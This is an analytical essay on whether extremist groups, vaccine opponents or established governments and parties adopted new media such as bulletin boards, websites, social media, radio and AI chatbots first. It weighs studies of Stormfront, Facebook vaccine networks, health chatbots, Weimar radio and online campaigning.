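The campaign spread instructions and news among supporters, and its videos of killings frightened opponents and drew international press coverage. It also put recruiters in touch with sympathisers abroad. Tens of thousands of foreigners travelled to Syria and Iraq to join Islamic State and similar groups. But many had friends or relatives who were already involved, and counting accounts cannot show how many would have stayed at home without Twitter.

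### Who else was online?

Historians of extremism look for extremists who went online, so the examples they find cannot show that extremists were quicker than other people. Suppose there were 100 extremist groups and 1,000 ordinary campaign groups, with a tenth of each online by 1985. A historian of extremism would describe the ten early extremist groups, probably leave out the other 90, and have no reason to mention the 100 ordinary groups that were just as early.

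Personal testimony has the same weakness. Mike German, a former FBI agent, told Smith that he first heard the word "email" from neo-Nazi skinheads. German specialised in domestic terrorism and spent much more time around neo-Nazis than around physicists, so he could have heard about email from neo-Nazis first even if physicists were using it earlier.

Refusals to adopt a technology are rarely recorded, but Smith found one. In 1982 Beam drove 800 kilometres to demonstrate a Commodore 64 to the Covenant, the Sword and the Arm of the Lord, an armed white-supremacist commune in Arkansas. Its second-in-command, Kerry Noble, thought the idea was preposterous. The members were construction workers, loggers and mechanics, and he told Beam that people would not sit there and tell a computer what to do.

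The Southern Poverty Law Center's *Intelligence Report* (1999) counted 474 hate groups and chapters in the United States and 163 hate sites in 1997, then 537 groups and 254 sites in 1998. The ratio of sites to groups was therefore 34% in 1997 and 47% in 1998. These ratios only approximate adoption rates, because individuals ran some of the sites and several chapters could share one. But they fit another count, in which almost half of the far-right groups and individuals that the Anti-Defamation League had catalogued in 1996 were online by 1997. About half of these supposed early adopters therefore had no site two years after Stormfront opened. Judging whether that was slow or fast would require the same figure for churches, trade unions or local party branches of similar size.

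Many others were online before Beam. American universities began linking their computers in 1969. A counterculture group in Berkeley put a public message terminal in a record shop in 1973, and two hobbyists in Chicago opened the first dial-up bulletin board in 1978. Environmental and peace campaigners built their own networks, EcoNet and PeaceNet, in the 1980s, around the same time as the white supremacists and for much the same purpose, to keep scattered activists in touch. By the early 1990s there were tens of thousands of bulletin boards, of which a few hundred, perhaps one in a hundred, served the far right.

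Dietz, Beam and Metzger had all set up bulletin boards by 1985, and so had people with quite different politics. They did so before Stormfront, which a 2017 article by Bartlett suggests was perhaps the first American political movement to set one up, in 1990.

The extremists did not think they were ahead. Beam wrote that computers had until then belonged to governments and large corporations. Harold Covington, a neo-Nazi who was begging supporters for a printer, a scanner and a "serious PC", complained that the movement's enemies already had the technology.

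Scientists began using computer networks about fifteen years before Beam, but they used them to exchange files and messages with colleagues, and almost nobody outside the universities could have read a public appeal anyway. Their knowledge of the technology did not lead them to use it for mass persuasion, which fits poorly with the hopeful view of AI persuasion, that science-minded actors will use new tools first. Beam intended to use networks for mass persuasion from the beginning, with far worse equipment. The record supports the claim that a few extremists were early and eager, and that they saw a political use for networks sooner than most people did, but it does not show that they were the first to use them.

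### What the pioneers kept

Stormfront is the best test of whether an early start lasts, because it stayed under the same owner for more than twenty years. The Southern Poverty Law Center's profile gives the site's registered membership for most of the dates below, and the center's *Largest White Supremacist Site May Have Been Hacked* (2012) gives the 2012 figure. The last two figures are Stormfront's own claims.

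| Date | Registered members |
|---|---|
| January 2002 | 5,000 |
| Early 2003 | 11,000 |
| Early 2004 | 23,000 |
| 2008 | 133,000 |
| February 2012 | 240,000 |
| May 2015 | 300,000 |

The table overstates how active Stormfront was. In 2008, only about 20,000 of its 133,000 members (15%) were believed to be active posters. Registration totals also tend to keep rising after people lose interest, since few close their accounts. Visits to the site were already falling in 2015, when Stormfront announced its 300,000th member.

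Stormfront's growth also offers little evidence that going online early helped. After seven years as the best-known site of its kind, it had 5,000 members. Nearly all the growth came later, when ordinary people had internet access and a new organiser, Jamie Kelso, had persuaded well-known far-right writers to post there. Outside events helped too. Black said 2,000 people joined the day after Barack Obama's election in 2008.

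However, membership is a bad measure of harm, because a forum that persuades very few people can still be dangerous if it encourages those prone to violence. The Southern Poverty Law Center linked almost 100 murders to registered users of the site.

Stormfront was already in trouble when Network Solutions put its domain name on hold on 25 August 2017. Early that year it had lost two leading figures and its ability to take donations by credit card within three months, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *High Profile Departures and Financial Woes Raise More Questions About Stormfront’s Future* (2017). International Business Times' *Stormfront* puts its audience at the time of the shutdown at nearly half a million visitors a month. The Washington Times (2017) reported that Stormfront's founder, Don Black, complained in a broadcast that he had received no warning. The site was back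 after just over a month, according to Wikipedia's *Stormfront (website)*. Stormfront's decline had started at least two years before the shutdown, so the shutdown cannot explain all of it.

Social media helped the movement as a whole, but Black lost his early lead to newcomers who found a larger audience there. Winter cites a George Washington University study which found that the number of people following American white nationalist movements on Twitter grew by 600% between 2012 and 2016. The younger activists of the "alt-right" did not need Black's two decades of experience, or even a website, because the public was already on Twitter and Facebook.

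The newcomers depended on companies that could expel them. Twitter began suspending Islamic State accounts in large numbers in 2015. In *The Islamic State's Diminishing Returns on Twitter* (2016), Berger and Heather Perez tracked English-speaking supporters and found that those who kept opening new accounts after suspensions ended up with far fewer followers. American extremist groups that Facebook and Twitter expelled have moved to Gab, a small social network that has since created a Hitler chatbot, and to the encrypted messaging app Signal. They can still coordinate on Signal, but they can't persuade strangers who happen to come across their posts.

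## Have vaccine opponents or health authorities been quicker with new tools?

Historians of extremism mostly study extremists, so they cannot say whether extremists or mainstream groups went online first. The vaccine debate is better documented because researchers have been counting both sides' web pages since about 2000. It is also a fair test of whether science-minded actors adopt new tools first, since health agencies have the evidence on their side and usually far more money than their opponents. But most of the studies measured how much each side published, and few can show when each side started.

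Vaccine opponents were publishing journals long before the web. *Vaccination Persuasion Online* traces these journals back to the *Anti-Vaccinator*, founded in Britain in 1869, two years after a new law on compulsory vaccination.

### What parents found in search results

In 2002 Davies, Chapman and Leask published a study of the results for "vaccination" or "immunisation" on seven leading search engines. According to Innovations Report's *"Anti" sites most likely to come up first during Internet searches*, 43% of the sites in the top ten results opposed vaccination, and many posed as official scientific sites.

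The choice of search term affects such results. Zimmerman, Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Vaccine Criticism on the World Wide Web*, searched for words such as "vaccine" and "vaccination" because earlier research had found far more critical sites with those terms than with "immunization". Doctors and agencies presumably preferred "immunization", so a parent who searched for that word would have found fewer critical sites.

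Zimmerman and colleagues searched the web in December 2003 and found 750 sites, of which they judged 78 to be critical of vaccines. The two reviewers agreed at first on only 22 of these, and a third reviewer settled the rest. Earlier researchers had found 51 such sites in 1999 and 22 in 2000. Zimmerman and colleagues thought the number might be growing, but the fall from 51 to 22 within a year suggests that the counts differed mainly because the search methods did.

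Of the 78 sites, 91% blamed vaccines for particular illnesses, 76% alleged a cover-up, and 37% showed pictures or told stories of children whom vaccines had supposedly harmed. Scientific literature was cited by 62%. Many sites used features that a printed journal could not offer, such as links to other critical sites (80%) and an email list or chat room (28%). Zimmerman and colleagues did not examine health agencies' sites in the same way, so their study is not evidence that opponents used these features earlier or more than the agencies did.

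The opponents' strong position in search results did not last. In January 2007, KevinMD's *Google is the haven of anti-immunization activists* relayed an informal check in which seven of Google's first ten results for "vaccination" were hostile to it and two came from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). A later Australian study, *An audit of the quality of online immunisation information*, rated 65 of 75 sites (87%) and 64 of 70 top hits (91%) as supportive of immunisation.

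The size of the change is uncertain because the two studies had only some search engines in common, and the 91% covers only the first result of each search, while the 2002 figure covered the first ten. The cause is also uncertain, since health agencies may have written better pages or search companies may have changed how they ranked them. If the ranking changed, health authorities regained the top spot mainly because of a decision by Google rather than their own speed.

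### The map of Facebook pages

Nadis reports in *Anti-Vaxxers' Social Networks are Ripe With People Susceptible to Their Misinformation* that in 2018 the physicist Neil Johnson looked up the vaccinations his son needed for school and came across parents discussing how to avoid them. Johnson had been studying terrorist and hate groups online. He and his colleagues at George Washington University and elsewhere mapped the Facebook pages involved in the vaccine debate and published the result in *Nature* in May 2020.

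They started with pages that discussed vaccines, followed the links from those pages to others, and sorted everything they found into pages for vaccination, pages against it and pages that took no side. *Ensemble of Opinion Dynamics Models to Understand the Role of the Undecided* (2022) uses the same data and gives these totals:

| Position | Pages | Followers | Followers per page |
|---|---|---|---|
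| Against vaccines | 317 | 4.2 million | 13,000 |
| For vaccines | 124 | 6.9 million | 55,000 |
| Neutral | 885 | 74 million | 84,000 |

Opponents had fewer followers than supporters but more than twice as many pages, and their pages were better positioned in the network. Their many small pages were scattered through the middle, among large neutral ones, while most supporters' pages formed tight groups at the edge and linked mainly to each other. A link meant that one page had publicly followed or liked another, which tends to bring the second page's posts into the first page's feed. An opponent therefore gains an audience whenever a neutral page, such as a parents' group, links to it.

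Johnson told Nadis he had expected to find the CDC and the Gates Foundation at the centre, with opponents "buzzing around the edges". He thought variety helped the opponents. Agencies' pages repeated one message, while opponents' pages mixed vaccines with other subjects, so people with different worries could find something that appealed to them.

The university's announcement, GW Today's *New Map Reveals Distrust in Health Expertise Is Winning Hearts and Minds* (2020), went further and described these pages as more effective than health agencies at reaching and engaging the undecided. A map of links is weak evidence for this, because a parent can follow a page without seeing, let alone believing, a post from another page it likes.

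The team also built a mathematical model of the pages' growth, which predicted that anti-vaccine views would dominate online discussion within ten years if current trends continued, according to Science's *Vaccine opponents are gaining in Facebook 'battle for hearts and minds'* (2020).

### What has happened to the forecast

The ten-year forecast runs until 2030, and nobody seems to have tested it directly. The best evidence on the trend comes from Kim and Kim (2021), in *The Information Ecosystem of Online Groups with Anti- and Pro-vaccine Views*. They pointed out that Johnson's team had analysed only 441 pages with a clear position, and had concentrated on links made by the pages' administrators. Kim and Kim collected 2,328 Facebook pages and groups and followed their posts from 2012 to November 2020.

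In an average month opponents wrote 74% of the posts, so they did dominate the conversation, as Johnson's map would suggest. But their share had been falling steadily since 2012. From early 2020, as the pandemic began, people also shared supporters' posts more than opponents' posts, for the first time in the data. Extending these trends would give the opposite of Johnson's forecast. (Kim and Kim could not see material that Facebook had already deleted, so moderation may explain part of the decline.)

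In the same data, vaccine opponents stayed active for longer. There were more pro-vaccine groups (1,206) than anti-vaccine groups (1,083) over the whole period, but anti-vaccine groups made up 58% of those active in a typical month. They lasted 3.3 years on average, compared with 2.1 for pro-vaccine groups, and an active one posted 2.4 times as much in a year. *Polarization of the Vaccination Debate on Facebook* (Schmidt, Zollo and colleagues, 2018) reported a similar pattern for 2010 to 2017, when 98 anti-vaccine pages produced about 190,000 posts and 145 pro-vaccine pages produced about 108,000. This looks more like persistence than an early start. A parent who blames a vaccine for a child's illness may post about it for years, while a health campaign may end when the outbreak is over or the budget runs out.

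Johnson's laboratory re-examined the network in *Long-term resilience of online battle over vaccines and beyond* (Illari, Restrepo and Johnson, 2025). The researchers report that 168 of 501 anti-vaccine pages (34%) disappeared between November 2019 and June 2025, compared with 37 of 211 pro-vaccine pages (18%). The anti-vaccine pages also lost 52% of their links. Even so, the researchers argue that the network's structure survived, with anti-vaccine pages still entangled with neutral pages and pro-vaccine pages still at the edge. They conclude that more deletion and fact-checking would achieve little.

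I'm not sure the evidence can carry that conclusion, since it rests largely on two network diagrams looking alike.

The study also followed pages the team already knew about, so it cannot show whether opponents have since founded many new ones. It counts 501 opposing pages in 2019, where the earlier data had 317, although the network is almost the same size. The team probably reclassified many pages it had once called neutral. If a recount can reclassify about a quarter of the neutral pages, a forecast based on page counts is fragile.

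Public opinion has moved in the direction Johnson feared. Illari and colleagues cite a finding that belief in the importance of childhood vaccines fell in 52 of 55 countries during the pandemic. But vaccine supporters were gaining on Facebook in 2020, so either their posts did not persuade many people or something else, such as anger at lockdowns, mattered more.

None of these Facebook studies settles who arrived first. Both sides were already active when the earliest counts began.

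### Chatbots for health and vaccines

The clearest early examples with AI come from health authorities. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization (WHO) used a digital assistant named Florence to answer questions on subjects including vaccines, according to Healthcare Digital's *WHO Health Chatbot Built on 'Humanised' GenAI*. On 2 April 2024, WHO launched Florence's successor, an avatar running on generative AI called S.A.R.A.H., the Smart AI Resource Assistant for Health (WHO, 2024). People could talk to it at any hour in eight languages.

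WHO was early to try an AI health chatbot, but this did not lead to routine use. By 19 April 2024, The Star's *AI-powered World Health chatbot is flubbing some answers* was reporting that the chatbot's advice was not always accurate. WHO's *S.A.R.A.H.* page now describes it as a research prototype "not currently in active public deployment". The page mentions nutrition, stress and giving up tobacco as its subjects, which are much less contentious than vaccines.

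The best evidence that a vaccine chatbot can work comes from China. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,671 parents of girls aged about 12 to 15. HPV is the virus that causes almost all cervical cancer, and parents in the areas studied had to pay for the vaccine. The researchers assigned 90 school classes to the chatbot and 90 to the usual local vaccine promotion. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and looked up its answers in a database of material from Chinese health authorities. Parents could choose between an "expert" persona, which gave detailed answers with references, and a warmer "nurse" persona.

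After two weeks, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had got their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% in the other group. In the chatbot group, 49.1% had consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6% in the other group. A typical user logged in once, and a typical session lasted 2.9 minutes.

But most of the 7.1% were bookings, which parents reported themselves. Only 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the comparison group had received a dose. Two weeks was a short time to get a dose, because the preferred version of the vaccine was scarce and waits often exceeded half a year.

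The chatbot also seems to have changed parents' behaviour but not their attitudes. In both groups, willingness to vaccinate fell slightly and confidence in the vaccine rose slightly, with no statistically significant difference between the groups on either measure. About three-quarters of the chatbot group had been willing from the start. The chatbot most likely helped willing parents to act, by answering practical questions and sending them to a doctor, and converted few opponents. Reminders may also have helped, because coordinators sent the chatbot group a link every four days and sent the other group nothing. The result is still useful to a health agency, which cares more about vaccinations than about attitudes. Experiments on conspiracy beliefs are better evidence on whether AI can change a sceptic's mind.

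Some programs that researchers call chatbots don't hold conversations. In *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, a trial among South Asians, the software sent prewritten messages and reminders twice a week for four weeks. Counting such programs as AI persuaders would overstate how far ahead health researchers are.

The use of AI by vaccine-critical groups is much less well documented, and no study appears to compare when the two sides adopted it. The public record is more complete for the authorities because health bodies announce their launches and researchers register their trials, while a campaigner can have ChatGPT write a hundred posts without telling anyone. Opponents could have started in the same week as WHO, or a year earlier, and the record might not show it.

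### What slows health bodies down

Hou and colleagues' trial shows roughly how much work a careful vaccine chatbot takes. Public health experts verified every item in the database. Six staff from local disease control centres and 20 parents tried the chatbot for two weeks, and the developers then revised it. Two ethics committees approved the study, each school's principal signed a letter, and parents had 14 days to opt out. The trial ended in May 2024, and the results appeared in April 2025. An agency launching a chatbot without a study could skip the randomisation and some of the paperwork but would still have to check the answers, while someone who wants a chatbot to recite alleged vaccine injuries can skip all of these steps.

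Legal risk also slows health authorities. If an official chatbot tells a parent that a vaccine is safe for a child with a dangerous allergy, the child may be harmed and the agency may be sued. *AI chatbots for promoting healthy habits* (2025) examines legal, ethical and societal problems even for chatbots that advise on sleep and smoking, where a mistake is usually less dangerous.

Agencies also have more to fear from embarrassment. The press reported S.A.R.A.H.'s errors within three weeks because the chatbot belonged to WHO, and would have ignored the same errors from an obscure anti-vaccine site. This fits Becker's explanation that central figures hold back from risky innovations because they have a reputation to lose.

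Defenders of these checks can reply that an agency is persuasive because of its reputation. The HPV chatbot worked largely by getting parents to talk to health professionals, which would be pointless if parents did not trust them. Illari and colleagues similarly argue that trust holds online communities together more than any single post does. If so, an agency that rushes out an unreliable chatbot could lose more from one scandal than it gained by launching six months early.

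I find this a convincing case for checking answers, but it does not justify every delay. After two weeks of the HPV trial, the chatbot group had about 53 more vaccinations or bookings per 1,000 parents than the comparison group. Parents who wait a year for a tool like that lose the benefit in the meantime. Checks also don't guarantee accuracy. S.A.R.A.H. made mistakes even though WHO built it from validated material.

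### When a vaccine critic runs the health department

Checking a chatbot against official sources works only as long as those sources are right. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary since 2025, founded Children's Health Defense, a group that has promoted doubts about vaccines, according to CBS News' *RFK Jr. tells anti-vaccine activists they have a friend* (2026). Children's Health Defense (2026) announced him as the keynote speaker at its conference that September.

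In November 2025 the CDC, which Kennedy oversees, rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism. The page had stated that studies show "no link", but the new version suggested that vaccines may cause autism, according to Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025). National Memo's *Kennedy Violates Agreement On CDC Vaccine Guidance, Putting Millions At Risk* (2025) reported that the change stunned the agency's own scientists. Both outlets are openly hostile to Kennedy, but less partisan journalists have also faulted his claims. Yandell, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *RFK Jr.'s Falsehood-Filled CNN Interview*, list several of his statements as false, misleading or baseless, including some about autism and vaccination. Seitz and Armour (2026), in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls*, report that his own research had not yet produced evidence of a link by August 2026, when the administration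 was already carrying out a presidential order to change childhood vaccinations.

At a summit of his Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) movement on 29 September 2026, Kennedy said that AI could "free us from medical tyranny" and give patients a better-informed second opinion than any doctor in the country. The White House launched a chatbot, America.gov, the same day. It is billed as giving answers "only from official government sources", and its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026) asked it 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects, and found that it got some things right and others wrong.

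The HPV chatbot in China also relied on official sources, and its answers were accurate because those sources were accurate. A chatbot that repeated the CDC's rewritten page would give parents a false impression in the government's name, even if no engineer had tampered with the model. Barnes's worry about systems that promote whatever the authorities currently believe applies here, although she imagined the authorities as mainstream experts. However, America.gov is a general guide to government services, and there is no evidence yet that it has changed anyone's mind about vaccines.

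Kennedy's allies got this platform through a presidential election and an appointment, along with a website whose reputation CDC scientists had built over decades, rather than by adopting technology early. A head start in AI would have given health agencies little protection, because the new leadership would have taken over their tools with everything else.

Vaccine critics have their own reasons to be slow to adopt AI. In *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts*, Perrone (2026) reports that some prominent MAHA figures objected to Kennedy's enthusiasm for AI because they thought the movement was getting too close to the corporate interests it used to scrutinise. The bioethicist Zeke Emanuel told Perrone that Kennedy had misunderstood the technology. He argued that AI models learn from the medical literature, so people who ask them for a second opinion will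 mostly get medical expertise back. A spokesperson for Kennedy's department replied that this was "one narrow use", and that the aim was to help people understand their own health data and make better decisions with their doctors.

If Emanuel is right, an ordinary chatbot is a poor tool for a vaccine critic, who would have to retrain it, instruct it to argue one side or change the sources it quotes. Anyone with some technical skill can do the first two, but only someone in Kennedy's position can change what the CDC publishes.

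## When have established parties and governments been first?

Radio in the Weimar Republic, Germany's first democracy, is a much larger precedent for WHO's early chatbots. Its governments had almost exclusive use of radio for politics from 1929 until January 1933. Few established actors have had a better head start, and economists have estimated how many votes it won them.

### German radio before and after Hitler

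German radio began in 1923 and 1924, when the state postal company and private investors set up nine regional broadcasters. A 1926 regulation banned political content, so listeners mostly heard concerts, plays, weather reports and popular lectures. In 1929, the Nazis and other right-wing parties organised a referendum against the reparations Germany owed after the First World War. The government campaigned against it on air, and political programmes with a pro-government slant became routine. In the 1930 election campaign, every major party got airtime except the Nazis and the Communists. The government was first because it controlled access to radio, not because it saw the medium's potential sooner than its opponents.

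*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares how the Nazi vote changed in places with good and poor radio reception. The researchers calculated signal strength in 958 districts from the position and power of the transmitters and the terrain in between. Transmitters stood near big cities, where people voted differently anyway, so they controlled for population, distance to the nearest city, religion, occupation and earlier voting. As a check, they looked at the 1928 election, when radio carried no politics, and found that reception had no effect on the Nazi vote.

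The Nazi vote grew enormously between 1928 and September 1930, but it grew less where people could listen to the radio. Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio the party would have won 22.3% in 1930 instead of 18.2%. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and gained control of the broadcasters. He had never been on the radio before, but he spoke on it 16 times in the five weeks before the March election. In that election the Nazi vote grew more where reception was good. Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio the party would have won 41.0% instead of 43.9%.

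The effect changed sign even when the researchers fixed each district's signal strength at its level in a single year, so new transmitters cannot explain the change. Violence and the arrest of Communist leaders also helped the Nazis in March 1933, but they would distort the estimate only if they were worse in places with better reception.

The government's near-monopoly on radio reduced the Nazi vote by about four percentage points, but the party still grew from 2.6% of the vote in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932. The government's head start in one medium gave it limited protection because the Nazis also had rallies, posters and newspapers, and they benefited from an economic depression.

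In the second half of 1932, Franz von Papen's government put the regional broadcasters under the Interior Ministry and ordered every station to air a daily "Government Hour". A few months later Hitler took over this centralised network, and with it the government's head start in radio. The centralisation probably made his takeover quicker, though Adena and colleagues do not test that. By the late 1930s radio was contributing to the persecution of Jews. In cities where the signal was one standard deviation stronger, the regime deported 21% more Jews, and before 1942 most deportations followed denunciations by ordinary Germans.

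Even when the Nazis controlled radio, their propaganda did not always persuade listeners. In places with little history of antisemitism, it reduced both deportations and antisemitic letters to a Nazi newspaper.

The CDC's website came under new control in a similar way when Kennedy took over the health department, and an official AI chatbot could too. Nobody can take over an open-weight model this way because other people already have copies on their computers, but that also means nobody can keep it from their opponents.

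### Father Coughlin's audience

Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest from the outskirts of Detroit, looks like the opposite case, an outsider who mastered radio when it was new. He started broadcasting in 1926 and turned to politics when the Great Depression hit. Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, puts Coughlin's audience in the 1930s at 30 million listeners a week.

But Coughlin was still a mainstream priest when he built that audience. CBS, a respectable national network, picked up his programme in 1930. After CBS dropped him a year later for refusing to tone it down, he bought time from individual stations. In 1933 he still supported President Roosevelt, who was popular, and told listeners that the choice was "Roosevelt or Ruin". He turned on Roosevelt over the next three years, and his broadcasts became openly antisemitic only in the late 1930s. His listeners followed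 him as he moved to the fringe.

Wang measured Coughlin's influence by comparing counties at a similar distance from similarly powerful transmitters, where hills happened to block more of the signal in some than in others. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to Coughlin lowered Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote by a little over two percentage points, though Roosevelt still won 46 of the 48 states. Most of the stations had already carried Coughlin in 1933, when he supported Roosevelt, so he is unlikely to have chosen them to hurt Roosevelt. Exposure to national stations that did not carry Coughlin had no comparable effect.

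In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), Wang said that Coughlin persuaded about 28% of his listeners to vote against Roosevelt. He compared this with a persuasion rate of about 11% for Fox News in an earlier study. Adena and colleagues calculated the same kind of rate for German radio, assuming four listening voters per subscription. They got 36.8% for the Weimar government's message against extremist parties in 1930 and 9.8% for the Nazis' appeal for votes in 1933.

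The two higher rates don't necessarily mean that democrats were better broadcasters than Nazis. Both are for messages against someone, which are easier to follow because people can do so by staying at home. The Nazis also had only five weeks, and they aimed their campaign at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio.

Coughlin was off the air by 1940 because the National Association of Broadcasters had barred stations in 1939 from selling time for controversial subjects. His effect on voting outlasted the broadcasts, according to Wang, so removing a persuader does not necessarily undo his influence.

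### Websites and social media

On the early web, no government or broadcaster rationed access, so the order of adoption depended more on money and enthusiasm. Margolis and Resnick (2000), in *Politics as usual*, argued that American politics tends to normalise whatever happens online, which gave the normalisation hypothesis its name. Minor American parties were ahead of the major ones online at first, but by 1996 the major parties had largely taken over. The hypothesis is about who ends up dominating, so evidence that outsiders adopted first cannot refute it.

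Gibson and McAllister's *Normalising or Equalising Party Competition?* follows the process over four Australian elections. It uses surveys of lower-house candidates from the two big political blocs and the Greens, a minor party but not a fringe one. The table shows the share of candidates who used each tool.

| Tool and year | Liberal–National | Labor | Greens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal website, 2001 | 56% | 41% | 26% |
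| Personal website, 2004 | 53% | 42% | 55% |
| Personal website, 2007 | 64% | 49% | 27% |
| Personal website, 2010 | 83% | 69% | 31% |
| Social network page, 2007 | 35% | 30% | 37% |
| Social network page, 2010 | 48% | 49% | 62% |
| Blog, 2007 | 13% | 6% | 20% |
| Blog, 2010 | 36% | 34% | 19% |

The big parties led on personal websites in every year except 2004, although Green candidates consistently rated the internet as more important for campaigning. Gibson and McAllister attribute this lead to cost. A personal website needed its own domain name and, increasingly, a professional designer, while a Facebook page was free and came with a template.

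The Greens' lead on social networks is uncertain, because a difference of this size could easily arise by chance in a survey of about 200 to 240 candidates. In blogging, the Greens were ahead in 2007 and well behind by 2010, but the survey worded its question differently the second time, so the size of the change is unclear.

It is hard to tell whether any of this won votes. Labor candidates with a personal website got about 2.4 points more than those without one, after allowing for incumbency, traditional campaigning and other factors. But this may be because well-organised candidates are more likely both to have a website and to win votes. Greens who used more social media tools also did slightly better. Liberal and National candidates who used more of them did worse, and Gibson and McAllister suspect that candidates with little hope of winning turned to social media as a last resort.

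Large parties led more clearly in a study of European elections. *The normalization of online campaigning in the web.2.0 era* (Koc-Michalska, Lilleker and colleagues, 2016) examined 228 party campaigns for the European Parliament in France, Germany, Britain and Poland in 2009 and 2014. Coders checked which features from a long list each party offered online in the last week of each campaign. In Germany in 2014, the largest parties had 50% of the interactive features on the list and the smallest had 16%. The smallest parties did worst overall, while a party's view of the European Union made no measurable difference. Koc-Michalska and colleagues call parties outside the national parliament "fringe", so their result concerns size and is little evidence about parties that institutions reject.

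The study found exceptions. In Britain in 2009, the larger parties outside parliament had more sophisticated online campaigns than the parties inside it, but they had lost this lead by 2014. Earlier British research had found the BNP ahead of all its competitors in interactive features, which makes it the best example here of a party that was both fringe and early. Germany's Pirate Party, part of a movement founded to defend internet freedom, had the highest score in the study, with 65% of the listed features compared with an average of about 30%. Such a party can probably find skilled volunteers to do work that a larger party would pay for.

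### Why the studies disagree

A Belgian study shows how much the answer depends on the measure. Belgium first allowed candidates to pay for online advertising in 2019, so none could legally have started earlier. *The coming of age for paid digital campaigning* (Vanden Eynde, Put and Maddens, 2022) uses the official spending declarations of 1,798 candidates. Among the 1,425 who had spent anything, 89% of incumbents and 76% of challengers had paid for digital tools. Yet the researchers conclude that challengers were more inclined to use them.

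The two findings are compatible because incumbents spent far more overall, an average of €25,618 against €3,789 for challengers. A candidate with nearly seven times the budget is more likely to spend at least a little on any given item. Among candidates with similar budgets and legal spending limits, an incumbent's odds of paying for digital tools were 59% lower than a challenger's. Among those who paid, challengers also spent a larger share of their money on digital tools, 16% against 13%.

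Although challengers were keener on digital tools, incumbents still spent more on them in euros. Applying those shares to the average budgets gives roughly €3,300 per incumbent and €600 per challenger, a more than fivefold difference. The comparison leaves out free posts, which might narrow the gap.

Fischer and Gilardi (2023), in *Level Playing Field or Politics as Usual?*, collected posts from 473 Facebook pages of parties, unions and other organisations for every Swiss national referendum vote from 2010 to 2020. In most campaigns the government's side posted more in total, but it also had more organisations, an average of 46 per campaign compared with 27 for the challengers. Individually, the challengers' organisations were more active and got more reactions. Facebook campaigns were also more evenly balanced than newspaper advertising, especially after 2014, so a cheap medium can reduce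 the government side's advantage.

Electoral rules may also affect which parties adopt first. Proportional representation gives small parties a better chance of seats, and so more reason to campaign. This is not enough to put them ahead, since large parties still led in the European Parliament elections that Koc-Michalska and colleagues studied, which were all proportional. Vanden Eynde and colleagues also expect strict spending limits to push candidates towards cheap tools.

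Timing is a more popular explanation. In a later book, Gibson described digital campaigning as a repeating cycle. Challengers experiment with a new tool, professional use becomes expensive, richer actors take over, and the cycle restarts with the next cheap tool. This is similar to the motivation-resource model of Dutch parties' use of social media. Gibson's cycle fits Australian blogs well, but not every case.

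Gainous, Segal and Wagner (2018), in *Is the equalization/normalization lens dead?*, found that in the 2012 American congressional elections, candidates who spent more on their campaigns got more electoral benefit from their social media reach, but by 2016 the benefit was greater for those who spent less. The cycle predicts the opposite order as a tool matures. One possible reason is that far more voters were using social media by 2016, so candidates no longer needed a large conventional campaign to draw attention to their accounts.

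### Data systems that took years to build

Some campaign technology was always expensive. Barack Obama's 2012 campaign used large databases and statistical models to decide which voters to contact and how. One of its systems, the Optimizer, used data from cable television boxes to place advertisements more efficiently. Kreiss and his colleagues used federal records and LinkedIn profiles to identify the people who worked on technology, digital media and data in presidential campaigns. They found 342 on Obama's 2012 campaign, 54 of them in analytics, and 87 on Mitt Romney's.

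Kreiss argues that a campaign cannot buy this kind of system ready-made or build it quickly. A party has to maintain its voter database between elections, keep people who know how to use it, and find the money for both when donors have lost interest. He compares only the two big American parties, but a small party with little money would find this harder.

Both parties were rich, so money doesn't explain the gap between the Democrats and the Republicans. The Republicans were out of the White House from 2009 and still fell behind, which counts against Karpf's theory that the party out of power innovates. Kreiss thinks a party changes course when it loses an election it believes it should have won. The Democrats felt that way about 2004 and rebuilt their technology. The Republicans blamed the economy for their loss in 2008 and didn't feel that way until they lost in 2012.

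The Democrats got the model for their rebuilding from an outsider, Howard Dean. Dean, a former governor of Vermont, lost the party's 2004 presidential primary, but his campaign attracted young programmers who had never worked in politics. After the election, 13 former staff members from his campaign and Wesley Clark's, which had also lost, founded 18 companies and organisations, some of which became prominent in Democratic politics. So outsiders developed many of the methods, and a large party later used them at a scale the outsiders could not have paid for.

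Obama was the underdog against Hillary Clinton in the 2008 primary, and Kreiss's team identified 54 technology and data staff on his primary campaign and nine on hers. But he was running within a major party. Candidates for lower offices could also use the party's database and license tools from firms that served it. For expensive systems, belonging to a large party may matter more than already holding office.

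These staff counts are only a rough guide to quality. They include 34 such people on John Kerry's 2004 campaign and six on George W. Bush's, but campaign professionals widely agree that Bush had the better voter data.

Among activists, too, resources seem to have mattered more than enthusiasm. In *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2019), the sociologist Jen Schradie compared 34 groups in North Carolina that campaigned for or against bargaining rights for public employees. The most active groups online tended to be conservative, hierarchical and better resourced, while groups of poorer workers did much less online. This seems to contradict Karpf, who found the successful internet-based groups of the 2000s mainly on the left, but he studied prominent national organisations. Schradie started from a political issue and included groups that barely used the internet, which makes her approach better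 for finding out who gets left behind.

### Price, rules and audience

In these cases, the cost of using a tool well was a better guide to who led than whether an actor was mainstream or fringe. Outsiders were often early with cheap tools, as the Greens were with blogs and the BNP with interactive features. Established parties led with personal websites and voter databases, which needed money and staff. The better-resourced side usually produced and spent more in total even when the other side was keener, as in Belgium and Switzerland.

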